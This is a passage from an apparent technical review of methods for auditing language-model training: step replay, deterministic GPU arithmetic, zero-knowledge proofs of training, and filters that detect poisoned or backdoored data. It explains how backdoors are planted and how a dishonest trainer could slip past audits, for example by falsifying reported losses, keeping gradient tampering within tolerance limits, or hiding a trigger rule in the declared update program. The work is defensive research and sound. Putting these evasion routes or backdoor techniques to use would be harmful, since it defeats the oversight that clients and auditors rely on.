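Liu and Sharma protect the program by obfuscation, which scrambles the code to make it hard to read or modify. They assume that the trainer can't forge the program's behaviour, copy its code for use elsewhere or change it unnoticed. They also watch for tampering with the Python code that runs alongside the program, but call this protection best-effort.

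They tested the software's security by giving it to an AI agent running Kimi K3 and asking the agent to produce a valid record for a model trained on undeclared data. The agent failed after eight hours. They did not commission a professional security audit, and the agent's failure is weak evidence that the software would withstand a developer with skilled staff, months to prepare and full control of the machine. The theoretical version of the method replaces the obfuscated program with cryptographic proofs, which are much slower.

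### Choosing steps that look suspicious

An auditor who could guess where the trainer had cheated would need fewer checks. *ReplayAudit*, the scheme for hired LoRA fine-tuning, tries to guide that guess with the trainer's own reports. The trainer records the loss, the size of the weight update and hashes of the training state and batch at every step, and saves a full checkpoint every five steps. After the run, the trainer seals all the records and checkpoints. The auditor then draws the sample of steps, loads the checkpoint before each one and replays the training from there.

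The auditor ranks the steps by how unusual their loss changes and update sizes are. Four fifths of the checks go to the most unusual 15 per cent, and the rest are spread across the other steps. Only a failed replay counts as evidence, not an unusual value by itself.

In one test, the trainer quadrupled the learning rate in five of 100 steps, and two of those five ended up among the 15 most unusual. With 12 checks, the auditor draws ten from those 15 steps and two from the other 90 that remain. The chance of picking at least one bad step is

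$$1 - \frac{\binom{13}{10}}{\binom{15}{10}} \cdot \frac{\binom{85}{2}}{\binom{90}{2}} \approx 91.5\%$$

An auditor who ignored the ranking would need 37 checks to have about the same chance. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, using the ranking cut the median time for a complete audit by 49 per cent, from 265 to 135 seconds. When ten steps had the wrong learning rate, the reduction was 67 per cent.

When the trainer skipped five updates, the audit took 38 per cent longer with the ranking than with plain random sampling, because none of the skipped updates looked unusual. The auditor needed 46 checks. The researchers worked out how many checks were needed by using their knowledge of which steps were bad, which a real auditor wouldn't have.

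The trainer also supplies the numbers used to rank the steps, and could falsify them. In another calculation for a 200-step run, the researchers replaced the reported values at the bad steps with smooth ones. An auditor following the ranking then needed 92 checks, compared with 74 for plain sampling. Replaying one of the bad steps would expose the false report, but only if the auditor picked that step to check.

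It is also unclear whether poisoned batches would stand out. *ReplayAudit* assumes in its simulations that they do, and the real training runs used to test the ranking contained skipped updates and altered learning rates but no backdoors. A batch with one poisoned document would probably look ordinary.

For the largest complete audit, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B for 100 steps with three deviations: a false loss at step 19, a false update size at step 35 and a skipped update at step 51. The audit sampled ten steps at random. The first seven passed, but at step 35 the trainer had reported an update size of zero and the replay gave 0.085, so the auditor rejected the run. The audit stopped there but still took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training. Replay also exposed the other two deviations when the researchers checked them directly, and a swapped batch in smaller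 tests.

Replaying from a checkpoint gives the auditor extra chances to catch a bad step, because the replay also runs every step between the checkpoint and the one being checked. If the first step after a checkpoint is bad, checking any step before the next checkpoint will expose it. With five skipped updates in 200 steps, ten steps chosen uniformly at random would include at least one of them 23 per cent of the time. The researchers calculate that the replays would cover at least one 55 per cent of the time.

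The trainer does most of the extra work. *ReplayAudit* requires the two results to match exactly, so the trainer has to use slower arithmetic that gives the same answer every time. The slower arithmetic and the record-keeping made training Qwen2.5-7B take 13 to 50 per cent longer, depending on the length of the text. The auditor needs the same type of GPU and software as the trainer, and access to the checkpoints and batches. The prototype generated random numbers locally instead of using drand, and it compared hashes of batches without proving that the batches came from the agreed dataset.

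### Comparing gradients instead of weights

*OVIG* also covers training that a client hires someone else to do, but it allows the trainer and auditors to use different hardware. The client publishes the task, and the trainer saves a checkpoint every $s$ steps and commits to the whole series after training. A random draw then selects some of the segments between checkpoints, and a committee replays each one and votes on whether it passes.

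For each selected segment, every committee member compares two sets of weights: those the trainer reported at the end and those from the replay. Instead of measuring the distance between them directly, the member runs the same batch through both and compares the gradients. When the weights differ by a small amount $\delta$, the gradients differ by about

$$\nabla L(W+\delta) - \nabla L(W) \approx H\delta$$

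where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. A difference therefore counts for more if it lies in a direction where the gradient changes quickly. The member sorts the gradient differences by size and compares them with limits at 23 percentiles. A single total could hide a large change in a few weights.

To set the limits, the researchers repeated honest training on ten kinds of GPU and then tripled the largest differences they saw. They tested four ways of cheating on a Qwen language model, the older language model BERT, an image classifier and an image generator:

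- leaving out one tenth of a batch
- reusing an old gradient
- calculating with less precision than agreed
- altering part of the input, such as a single token

The committee's check rejected all the altered segments and none of the honest ones.

In a harder test, the trainer knew the limits and stayed within them. At each step, this trainer mixed the honest gradient with one designed to change particular predictions, using as much of the second as the check would allow. The researchers chose predictions that were already close to changing. With no check, the attack on Qwen3-4B changed 86 per cent of them, and under the gradient check it changed none. A check based on the distance between weights also stopped the attack when the committee replayed one step at a time. With 2,000-step segments, the attack succeeded every time against that check but still failed against the gradient check.

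These results apply only to segments that the committee replays. If it replays 5 per cent of all segments and the trainer tampers with one, the committee misses the attack 95 per cent of the time. The adaptive trainer also varied only the strength of the attack and did not search for better directions. A well-made backdoor has little effect on inputs without the trigger, so it might barely change the gradients on an ordinary batch. *OVIG* did not test this and excludes attacks on the optimizer state.

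The compute and storage estimates are for a million steps of fine-tuning a part of Qwen3-4B that has about 25 million weights. With a five-member committee and 5 per cent of the 2,000-step segments checked, total compute rises by 14.3 per cent. Saving checkpoints every 2,000 steps instead of every step cuts storage from 90.6 tebibytes to 46.5 gibibytes.

Honest trainers can fail the check because its limits come from measurements. False alarms were rare in most tests, but when the researchers set the limits on one dataset and used them on another, the check rejected 1.1 per cent of honest segments. At that rate, an honest trainer would fail about one in four audits of 25 segments, so the auditor should set new limits for each dataset.

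Financial penalties are supposed to make up for the low chance of detection. The trainer pays a deposit and loses it if a segment fails the check. For the example task, the required deposit is about 493 dollars if the committee checks 5 per cent of segments and about 2,436 dollars if it checks 1 per cent. These sums are suited to deterring a trainer who wants to save on computing. If a backdoor affected one segment and were worth a million dollars to the trainer, the paper's formula would require a deposit of about 21 million dollars at 5 per cent checking. The scheme also depends on most committee members being honest and on someone setting the limits honestly.

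### Which systems raise the alarm during training

Only the method of Liu and Sharma can raise an alarm while the model is still training. Its recording program replays a selected step almost immediately and can stream the records to the auditor. Most of the delay is the wait until a bad step is selected. The other two schemes draw their samples only after the trainer has sealed the whole run, so they reduce the work of a later audit but save no training compute.

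| | Liu and Sharma | *ReplayAudit* | *OVIG* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest alarm | Shortly after a bad step that the draw selects | After the run | After the run |
| Who replays the steps | A program on the trainer's machine | The auditor | A committee |
| Largest language model tested | 2.02 billion parameters, for cost | 7 billion, for a complete audit | 4 billion, with a small part trained |
| Added cost | Up to 19% more training time | 13–50% more training time at 7 billion parameters, plus the audit | 14.3% more compute in total, with 5% of segments checked |
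| Main point of trust | The trainer cannot break the program | The trainer cannot predict the draw, and the auditor may see the data | Most of the committee is honest, and the trainer responds to penalties |

An auditor could adapt the two later schemes by asking the trainer to seal the records in instalments, say every 2,000 steps. A new draw after each instalment would determine what to replay, so an alarm could come soon after that instalment ends. Neither paper tested this, and the ranking in *ReplayAudit* would have to work without later steps for comparison.

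### Poison that the trainer declares

Replay cannot detect poison that is part of the declared data, so all three systems miss it however many steps the auditor checks. *ReplayAudit* simulates this case as a control, and the detection rate is zero.

The declared update program has the same problem. Liu and Sharma let a trainer keep this program private, provided that every step uses the same one. A short rule that replaces the correct answer with a refusal whenever a certain word appears could fit within the size limit, and every replay would reproduce its effect. This attack follows from the protocol's design, but they did not test it. An auditor would have to read the program to find the rule.

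Liu and Sharma's records do let an auditor search the training data for known poison. For every batch, the program hashes each run of $L$ consecutive tokens. The auditor hashes a passage in the same way and looks for a match. This can check whether the trainer used the passage (an inclusion query) or left it out (an exclusion query). With only the final model and the records, an outsider can check that the trainer did not use a given set of test questions. To confirm the full training data, the outsider also needs access to the data.

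If a researcher discovered a poisoned web page months after a model's release, an auditor could use the records to find out whether the model trained on it, how many times and at which steps, without seeing the rest of the data. If the first match were at step 40,000, an earlier checkpoint would be a safe place to restart, at least with respect to that page.

The query finds only exact matches of at least $L$ tokens, so changing one token in every $L$ would hide a passage. The query would also work poorly on the gibberish documents of Souly and colleagues, which had only the trigger in common. If the trigger were shorter than $L$ tokens, even an auditor who knew it could not search for it alone.

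## Can a step be reproduced exactly, or proved without rerunning it?

Most replay methods need a tolerance, because two honest runs of the same step can end with slightly different weights. An auditor would not need one if the step gave identical weights on every machine, or if the trainer could prove mathematically that the step was correct. Researchers are working on both approaches.

### Why two honest runs differ

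Computers round the result of almost every addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. It rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and it rounds 100 + 0.8 to 101:

$$(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100, \qquad 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 101$$

Real computers keep more digits, but the same thing happens in the last digits. A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of threads and then combines the partial sums. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, by Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, explains that different GPU models add the same numbers in different orders because they differ in the number and size of their computing units and in memory speed.

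*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes other reasons why chips produce different results. Some hardware rounds once when calculating $a \times b + c$, and some rounds twice. Apple's GPUs turn extremely small numbers into zero, whereas NVIDIA's keep them by default. Two chips can also produce different random numbers from the same seed.

PyTorch, a widely used library for training models, has a deterministic mode that makes a run repeatable. But it guarantees this only for one release on one platform, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026). The step-by-step method of Seddik and colleagues therefore assumes that the trainer and auditor use identical hardware.

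Suppose that rounding makes honest results on two kinds of GPU differ by up to 0.001, and that replacing a whole batch moves the weights by 0.1. Under plain gradient descent, a tolerance of 0.001 would let the trainer replace 1 per cent of every batch undetected. One of Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents, which makes up a third of 1 per cent of a batch, would move the weights by only about 0.0003. A tolerance low enough to catch it would also flag honest trainers. If both sides always got identical weights, the tolerance could be zero, and even one altered document would almost certainly be detected.

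### Recording which way the trainer rounded

Srivastava and colleagues get identical results by having the trainer and the auditor calculate with more digits than they need and then round. Hardware differences affect only the last of the extra digits, so rounding usually removes the differences. Rounding fails when a result is close to halfway between two rounded values. Suppose both sides round to one decimal place, and the trainer gets 2.4501 where the auditor gets 2.4499. The trainer rounds to 2.5 and the auditor to 2.4. To prevent this, the trainer records that it rounded up, and the auditor does the same.

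The auditor must not copy every rounding decision the trainer makes. Suppose both are rounding to one decimal place, and the trainer gets 2.5001 while the auditor gets 2.4999. Both should end at 2.5, but the trainer rounds down to get there and the auditor rounds up. If the auditor copied the trainer and rounded down, it would end at 2.4. The trainer therefore records only the decisions made near a halfway point between two rounded values.

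This gave exactly the same weights on three types of NVIDIA GPU, for an image classifier with 23 million parameters and a version of GPT-2 with 117 million. The two sides can then settle a dispute by comparing hashes. Each builds a Merkle tree, in which the bottom row holds the hashes of the checkpoints and every hash above it combines the two below. If the top hashes differ, the two sides follow the mismatch down to the first checkpoint where they disagree. For 18,000 checkpoints, this takes about 15 comparisons. A judge then needs to examine only the short stretch of training before that checkpoint, which protects an honest trainer from a false accusation.

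The auditor still has to retrain the whole model. Srivastava and colleagues call the method optimistic because a client asks for an audit only after noticing suspicious behaviour, by which time the trainer has usually finished. The rounding records for GPT-2 take up about 18 megabytes per step, according to *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025). Over 18,000 steps, that would come to 324 gigabytes. Arun and colleagues also object that nothing guarantees that hardware differences will stay within the extra digits.

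### Two trainers and one disputed calculation

Arun and colleagues work mainly at Gensyn, a company that aims to pool computing power from many untrusted machines. In their method, Verde, a client gives the same training program to two trainers. If the final hashes match, the client accepts the model. If they differ, an auditor with little computing power finds out who is wrong:

1. Both trainers send the hashes of the checkpoints they saved, and the auditor finds the first pair that differ.
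2. Both trainers rerun the segment before that point and save checkpoints at shorter intervals. They repeat this until the dispute concerns a single step.
3. Both send hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation in that step, such as a matrix multiplication. The auditor finds the first operation on which they disagree.
4. If they disagree about the operation or its inputs, the auditor checks these against the declared model and the hashes that both sides have already accepted. If they disagree only about the output, the auditor recomputes that one operation.

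The last calculation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The trainers do more work. If each saves $N$ checkpoints per round, the share of the training they have to repeat is at most

$$\frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{N^2} + \frac{1}{N^3} + \cdots = \frac{1}{N-1}$$

or about 5 per cent for 20 checkpoints and 1 per cent for 100.

At least one of the trainers must be honest. If both cheat in the same way, their hashes match and the auditor never gets involved. The client also pays for two complete runs, so the method costs at least as much as full retraining, but the second run can take place alongside the first. Verde compares the results at the end, but the trainers could exchange hashes whenever they save a checkpoint. With 20 evenly spaced checkpoints, they would then find a mismatch before another 5 per cent of the run had passed. Arun and colleagues did not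 test this variation.

Verde works only if honest trainers always get identical results, so the team wrote RepOps, a library that fixes the order of operations. In a matrix multiplication, for example, each entry of the result is a sum. RepOps lets a GPU calculate many entries at once, but makes it add the terms of each entry in a set order.

This slows training. On an NVIDIA A100, training a Llama model with 1 billion parameters took 67 per cent longer than with ordinary software, and on the smaller T4 it took 374 per cent longer. LoRA fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter Llama took 126 per cent longer. All these tests ran on one GPU with 32-bit numbers, whereas developers train large models on many GPUs and mostly with 16-bit numbers.

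### A run that anyone can replay

Gensyn has since extended RepOps to a cluster. In September 2026, Donaghy and colleagues released OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters trained on 400 billion tokens. They published the data, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every step. Anyone can replay a step on an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor and should get the same result to the last bit.

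The cluster had 48 GPUs, and each handled part of every batch. The data order depends only on the seed and the dataset, not on the number of GPUs, and the GPUs combine their gradients in a fixed order. An auditor with one machine processes each GPU's part in turn and adds up the gradients in that order.

Donaghy and colleagues say their method takes about five times as long as optimised PyTorch, excluding hashing. With a hash after every step, as in the real run, the cluster processed 169,400 tokens per second, 6.7 times slower than PyTorch's 1.136 million. The training took 27.8 days, and at PyTorch's speed it would have taken about four. The team expects to remove most of the hashing time by calculating the hashes on the GPUs. They had already switched to 8-bit numbers to save time, and the model's final loss was about 0.2 higher than that of a 16-bit version trained in PyTorch.

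Replaying a step also takes a while, because each one covers 4.7 million tokens. At the speeds the paper measured, a single H100 would need about 15 minutes. To check a step between two published checkpoints, an auditor would first have to reproduce every step since the earlier checkpoint, which could take a day. Donaghy and colleagues hope that many volunteers will each check a few steps.

Even when the results match exactly, the auditor still has to trust the software. If RepOps, which the paper describes as proprietary, contained a hidden rule that altered some updates, the trainer and the auditor would both reproduce the altered updates, and their results would still match. To rule this out, an auditor would have to read the library's code or write an independent version that gives the same results.

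### Exact results on the same hardware

Much of this overhead comes from matching results across different kinds of chip. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) gives a slowdown of only 1.6 to 8.2 per cent when a 7-billion-parameter Llama model was made to train identically each time on the same type of hardware, eight H100s. Some developers already train this way because it makes faults easier to find. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it built deterministic training software with minimal overhead.

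The slowdown is larger in some parts of training and in some set-ups. *DASH* (2026) reports that deterministic mode cuts the speed of the backward pass through the attention layers by up to 37.9 per cent. It also presents a new schedule that makes this pass up to 1.28 times as fast as the existing deterministic version. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that when developers split individual layers across several GPUs, fixing the order of the sums between them reduces communication bandwidth by 64 to 89 per cent.

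| Method | Where results match exactly | Time to train, compared with ordinary software |
|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | Three types of NVIDIA GPU, with the trainer's rounding records | 1.2–1.4 times, as Arun and colleagues report it |
| Arun and colleagues | Different NVIDIA GPUs, one per trainer | 1.7 times on an A100 and 4.7 times on a T4, for a 1-billion-parameter model |
| Donaghy and colleagues | NVIDIA GPUs, Apple GPUs and ordinary processors | About 5 times, or 6.7 times with hashing |
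| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | The same type of GPU | 1.02–1.08 times |

An auditor who can get the same GPUs as the trainer can therefore require an exact match, with far less overhead than OPEN-1B. A mismatch would still not prove dishonesty, because chips occasionally make errors without warning. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list telling such errors from tampering as an open problem. Replaying the step on a second machine would at least rule out an error on the auditor's side.

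Exact results also matter for reinforcement learning, where the auditor has to regenerate the model's answers as well as repeat the updates. A tiny rounding difference can change one token and then the rest of the answer. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) presents software that gives the same answers regardless of how many GPUs the model is split across, and makes the answer-generating and training programs produce bit-identical results. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) gets identical results from a model's linear layers on three generations of NVIDIA GPU. An auditor would need something like these methods to check reinforcement learning exactly, though neither is itself an audit method.

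### How a proof can replace a replay

A zero-knowledge proof lets a trainer show that a calculation is correct without revealing the private numbers in it. The trainer commits to the data and weights. The trainer's software then turns the calculation into a long list of equations and produces a proof that the committed values satisfy them all. The auditor checks the proof quickly, without repeating the calculation.

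Such a check is possible because testing an answer can take much less work than finding it. Suppose the trainer claims that multiplying two matrices $A$ and $B$, each with 1,000 rows and columns, gives $C$. Repeating the calculation in the usual way takes a billion multiplications. The auditor can instead choose a random column of numbers $r$ and test whether

$$A(Br) = Cr$$

which takes three million. If $C$ is wrong, a random $r$ will almost certainly expose it. Proof systems use related tests and add a layer of cryptography that hides the matrices.

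Rounding is a problem here too, because it would make the two sides of the equation differ slightly even if the trainer were honest. Most proof systems avoid this by using whole numbers, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that they then prove a slightly different calculation from the one the GPUs carried out.

Producing the proof is also slow. Arun and colleagues estimate that it takes at least 10,000 times as much work as the calculation itself. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system, Kaizen, took 882 seconds to prove a single training step on an image classifier with 10 million parameters. At that rate, proving 18,000 steps would take six months.

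### What the newer systems prove

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to prove the training process itself, though only for LoRA and similar methods. The proof shows that the final model was produced from public starting weights by running the declared training program on data the trainer had committed to. A trainer who used an undeclared batch could not produce a valid proof.

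The reported proving time is 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step, so a fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps would need roughly five to nine hours. The auditor can check the final proof in less than a fifth of a second. To make the proofs practical to compute, the system replaces some of the model's functions with approximations, which raised perplexity by 2 to 3 per cent.

Liang and colleagues' system proves a checkpoint's loss on test sequences, although the "PoT" in its name stands for proof of training. The trainer first commits to the checkpoint's weights, and the auditor then chooses the sequences. The proof covers one forward pass but not the backward pass or the optimizer, so it gives no evidence of how the trainer produced the weights.

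For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, the proof takes 41 to 59 seconds. This figure adds up separate timings of the main operations, run on made-up numbers of the right dimensions with 512 tokens. Committing to the weights takes another 138 to 206 seconds. At three to four minutes per checkpoint, an auditor could use the method several times during a run. But like any behavioural test, it would reveal a backdoor only if the auditor's sequences contained the trigger. Its advantage is that the trainer can keep the weights secret and cannot swap in a cleaner model after seeing the test.

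Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to prove the pretraining of models with hundreds of billions of parameters, using the number formats that GPUs really use. They have published a design and have not built the system. It would work as follows:

1. Before training, the trainer commits to the data, the starting weights and a description of the model and training procedure.
2. During training, the GPUs hash selected intermediate results. Recording devices on the network hash the traffic between machines, so that the trainer cannot invent a run that never took place.
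3. The auditor picks a step at random, during or after the run.
4. The trainer reruns that step and proves that a random sample of its results follows from the committed values.

The design saves work by proving only samples. For a matrix product, the auditor would pick 4,605 entries. If 1 per cent of the entries were wrong, the chance of the sample missing all of them would be $0.99^{4605}$, or less than one in $10^{20}$. If only one entry in 100,000 were wrong, the sample would include a wrong one just 4.5 per cent of the time (calculated from the paper's method). A poisoned batch would change far more than one entry in 100,000, but a direct edit to a few weights might not.

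They estimate that the design would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model, mainly to make the run deterministic, and that a working prototype is about three years away. Their riskiest open problem is proving the backward pass, which they say nobody has done for a model with even a million parameters. Liang and colleagues report that Kaizen did this for a model with 10 million, so the unsolved part is presumably proving it in the GPU's own number formats. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token.

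### What the auditor has to see

An auditor who replays a step normally needs the data, the weights and the training code. A company may refuse to hand these over, especially to a competitor or a foreign government. Verde does not solve this, because the second trainer needs everything the first one has. OPEN-1B avoids the problem by making everything public.

Shavit suggests a neutral computer cluster, which could rerun the step. The auditor's program could read everything there, but the people on both sides would learn only whether the step passed. If the cluster had the same type of GPUs as the trainer, it could also reproduce the step exactly with little overhead. Both sides would have to trust the cluster, and the trainer would still have to send it the weights.

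Jin and colleagues keep the weights on the provider's machines. They use a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that runs a program without interference from the machine's owner and signs a statement identifying that program. The client chooses a few layers and steps, the sealed program recomputes them, and the client receives only the verdict. The method checks small blocks because these environments have limited memory. The client has to trust the chip and the secrecy of its signing key. Srivastava and colleagues warn that if an attacker extracts the key from even one GPU, clients lose all security guarantees. Liu and Sharma's signed records also keep the data private, but they depend on software that the trainer must not break.

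| Method | Training data | Weights | What the auditor has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary replay | Visible | Visible | The auditor's own hardware and software |
| Verde | Visible | Visible to the other trainer | At least one of the trainers |
| Jin and colleagues | Supplied by the client | Hidden | The sealed part of the processor |
| Liang and colleagues | Not part of the check | Hidden | The proof system |
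| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues (design only) | Hidden | Hidden | The proof system and the network recorders |

Proofs allow the most secrecy. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design keeps even the description of the model and training procedure private. But a proof, like a replay, does not detect poison in the declared data, and when that data is secret, the auditor cannot search it for poison either.

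Their answer is to prove facts about the data as well. The trainer would run a public classifier, a program that flags unwanted text, on a random sample of the committed examples and prove the result. This could show that a dataset contains little of a common kind of text, but it would be a poor way to find a backdoor. In the largest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the data. A sample of 10,000 passages of similar length would have about a 1.6 per cent chance of including a poisoned one, and the classifier would still have to flag it.

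A proof that covered the whole dataset would be more useful. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes an earlier system, ZkAudit, in which the trainer commits to the data and weights and proves that training produced the model. Auditors can later ask for the result of any calculation on the data and weights. An auditor who suspected a particular trigger could find out how many examples contained it without reading any of them. Liang and colleagues cite a ZkAudit result for an image classifier with 3.5 million parameters, for which each training step took 328 seconds to prove.

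## Can poisoned examples be recognised as the model learns from them?

Replay cannot reveal poison in the declared data, so the auditor has to examine the examples, either before training or as each batch enters the model. Researchers have tried to identify poisoned examples by their loss, their gradients and the behaviour they are likely to teach.

### Images that a classifier learned too quickly

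The work on loss began with image classifiers. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) tested nine attacks, each poisoning a tenth of CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small pictures in ten classes. For six of the attacks, the average loss on the poisoned pictures was close to zero after two epochs, while the loss on clean pictures fell slowly. Poisoned pictures are easier to learn because a small pattern in the corner is enough to predict the attacker's chosen class, whereas a classifier needs many features to recognise a cat.

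The losses of poisoned and clean pictures overlap a lot, which the averages don't show. After 20 epochs, the researchers picked out the 1 per cent of pictures with the lowest loss. With a simple patch as the trigger, only 26 per cent of these were poisoned, compared with 10 per cent for a random pick. By then the classifier had also learned many clean pictures well.

To widen the gap, they changed the loss $\ell$ of each example during early training:

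$$\ell' = \operatorname{sign}(\ell - \gamma)\,\ell, \qquad \gamma = 0.5$$

Above 0.5, training works as usual. Once an example's loss falls below 0.5, the sign flips and training pushes the loss back up. This holds clean pictures near 0.5, but poisoned ones, according to Li and colleagues, fall fast enough to escape. The complete method has four stages:

1. Train for 20 epochs with the changed loss.
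2. Set aside the 500 pictures (1 per cent) with the lowest loss.
3. Train normally on all the data for 60 epochs to recover accuracy.
4. For the last 20 epochs, raise the loss on those 500 pictures so that the model unlearns the link between trigger and class.

With the changed loss, all 500 of the pictures singled out in the simple patch attack were poisoned. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the attacks' average success rate fell from 98 to 8 per cent. The last stage is essential because about 4,500 other poisoned pictures remain in the data. When Li and colleagues instead deleted the 500 and retrained from scratch, the backdoor still worked every time.

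The method sets aside 1 per cent of the data whether or not any of it is poisoned. This can protect a model, but an auditor cannot treat it as evidence of an attack.

### Why low loss is a poor sign in pretraining

Li and colleagues compared pictures that the classifier had already seen 20 times. A language model reads most of its pretraining documents about once, so the auditor gets one useful loss measurement per document, taken before the model has learned from it. A low loss at that point mostly means that the text resembles something common, such as a software licence. Later poisoned documents may become easier to predict as the model learns the backdoor, but to see that trend the auditor would have to know which documents carry the same backdoor.

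Looking for low loss would miss the gibberish attack, because a model cannot learn to predict random tokens. Its loss on them stays near the natural logarithm of the vocabulary size, or about 10.8 for 50,000 tokens, which is far above its loss on ordinary text. An auditor could look for high loss, but would also flag damaged text and rare languages. Neither rule would help much with the prose notes that Hu and colleagues used to poison terminal agents, since the loss on those notes should be about the same as on other prose. These predictions follow from how the loss works and still need testing.

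The premise is more plausible in fine-tuning, where a model may pass through a small dataset several times. Even there, an attacker could try to write examples whose loss stays high. Li and colleagues concede that this might defeat their method and leave the problem for future work.

### Grouping examples by their gradients

The gradient of a single example shows how that example would change the weights, so an auditor can examine it before the model has learned anything. Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, built a filter called GraCeFul on this idea. It runs before fine-tuning:

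1. Pass each example through the model on its own and compute the gradient of the LM head. For Llama-2-7B, this is a table of about 131 million numbers.
2. Apply a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the table as a sum of waves, and keep the 1/64 of the result with the lowest frequencies.
3. Compress what remains to 32 numbers per example.
4. Sort the examples into two groups by similarity and discard the smaller group.

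The researchers tested the filter on four question-answering datasets of 3,401 to 5,000 examples, with 10 per cent of each poisoned. It found 87 to 100 per cent of the poisoned examples, and its reported scores imply almost no false alarms. After filtering, the attack success rate was zero in every test. An older method, CUBE, groups examples by the model's internal activations after an epoch of training. It found all the poisoned examples in the Llama tests, but its scores on one dataset imply that it also discarded about a third of the clean examples.

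GraCeFul also takes fairly little extra time. On one dataset, filtering took 40 minutes and fine-tuning then took 234, compared with 252 minutes for fine-tuning without a filter. An auditor who recomputes the LM head at every step, as Seddik and colleagues propose, already has the activations and predictions that determine these gradients. The two checks could probably share that computation, though this wasn't tried in either paper.

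The attacks in these tests were unusually easy to separate. Every poisoned answer ended with the same invitation to click a link, whereas normal answers averaged only about five tokens. All the poisoned examples therefore affected the same rows of the LM head. An attacker who varied the answers would leave a weaker pattern. Wu and colleagues varied the layer and the grouping method but did not test the gradients without the transform, so it is unclear how much the transform contributes.

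Discarding the smaller group also causes a problem when there is no poison, because it removes clean examples. In a pretraining corpus with 250 poisoned documents, the two groups would more likely be something like computer code and prose than poisoned and clean documents.

### Checking labels with an existing model

Another method looks for labels that do not fit their inputs. *PKAD* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024) uses an existing language model, such as Google's Gemma-7B, to check text classification datasets. If an attacker adds a trigger to a football report and labels it "world news", Gemma's activations for the report will probably still resemble those for other sports articles.

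The method first finds the layer that best separates the classes. It then measures the distance $d_c(x)$ from each example $x$ to the centre of each class $c$, taking account of how spread out the class is. For an example with the label $y$, the mismatch is

$$m(x) = d_y(x) - \min_c d_c(x)$$

If the football report is 9 units from "world" and 4 from "sports", its mismatch is 5. The examples with the largest mismatches become the first suspects. A simple classifier then learns to distinguish the suspects from examples whose labels fit, and searches the dataset for more suspects. Both steps repeat until the list of suspects stops changing.

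Chen and colleagues tested the method on six datasets in which 2 per cent of the examples were poisoned, using four kinds of trigger: inserted words, an inserted sentence, altered syntax and altered style. With Gemma-7B, the method found 66 to 100 per cent of the poisoned examples and flagged 0 to 3.7 per cent of the clean ones. With the weaker Llama-2-7B, it sometimes found less than 2 per cent of the poisoned examples.

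A low false alarm rate can still produce many false alarms when poison is rare. In the altered-style test on AG News, a set of news articles, the method found 70 per cent of the poison and flagged 1.27 per cent of clean examples. Among 10,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned, that means about 141 correct alarms and 124 false ones. The paper reports an F1 score of 82 per cent for this result, but the usual F1, which penalises false alarms in proportion to their number, would be about 60 per cent. The published scores instead match an average of the share of poison found and the share of clean examples not flagged.

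An attack can also succeed when the method misses only a small share of the poisoned examples. On BeaverTails, a dataset of safe and unsafe answers, the method removed 93 per cent of the poisoned examples with altered syntax, yet the attack still worked half the time.

The user also has to guess the share of poison in advance. When 2 per cent of the AG News data was poisoned, a guess of 2 per cent wrongly flagged 0.2 per cent of clean examples, and a guess of 10 per cent wrongly flagged 7.2 per cent. The method does not address clean-label attacks, in which the poisoned text and its label appear to match. Pretraining text has no labels, so the method would need a substitute for them to check it.

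### Scoring examples by the behaviour they teach

If the auditor can name the behaviour they fear, they can estimate how strongly each example promotes it. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) do this for character traits such as malice or flattery in *Persona Vectors*. They prompt a model to show a trait and then its opposite, and average its activations over each set of answers. The difference between the two averages is the persona vector, a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to the trait.

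To score a training example, they have the model write its own answer $y'$ to the same prompt $x$ and compare it with the answer $y$ in the training data:

$$\Delta P = \big(a(x, y) - a(x, y')\big) \cdot \hat v$$

Here $a$ is the average activation over the answer and $\hat v$ is the persona vector scaled to length 1. If the training answer scores 4.0 along the vector and the model's own answer scores 1.5, the difference is 2.5, and training on the example should push the model towards the trait. Subtracting the model's own score matters because an answer the model would have given anyway teaches it little.

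The average score over a dataset helps predict how far fine-tuning will shift the trait, but it would be a poor way to find a backdoor. If one example in a thousand scored 2.5 and the rest scored zero, the average would be 0.0025. The auditor would have to look at individual scores, and would need a vector for the behaviour the backdoor produces. A polite refusal, for example, might not score highly on a vector for malice.

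Influence functions are a more general tool. They estimate how some measure of behaviour $f$ would change if one training example counted slightly more:

$$I(x_i) = -\nabla f(W)^{\top} H^{-1} \, \nabla \ell(x_i; W)$$

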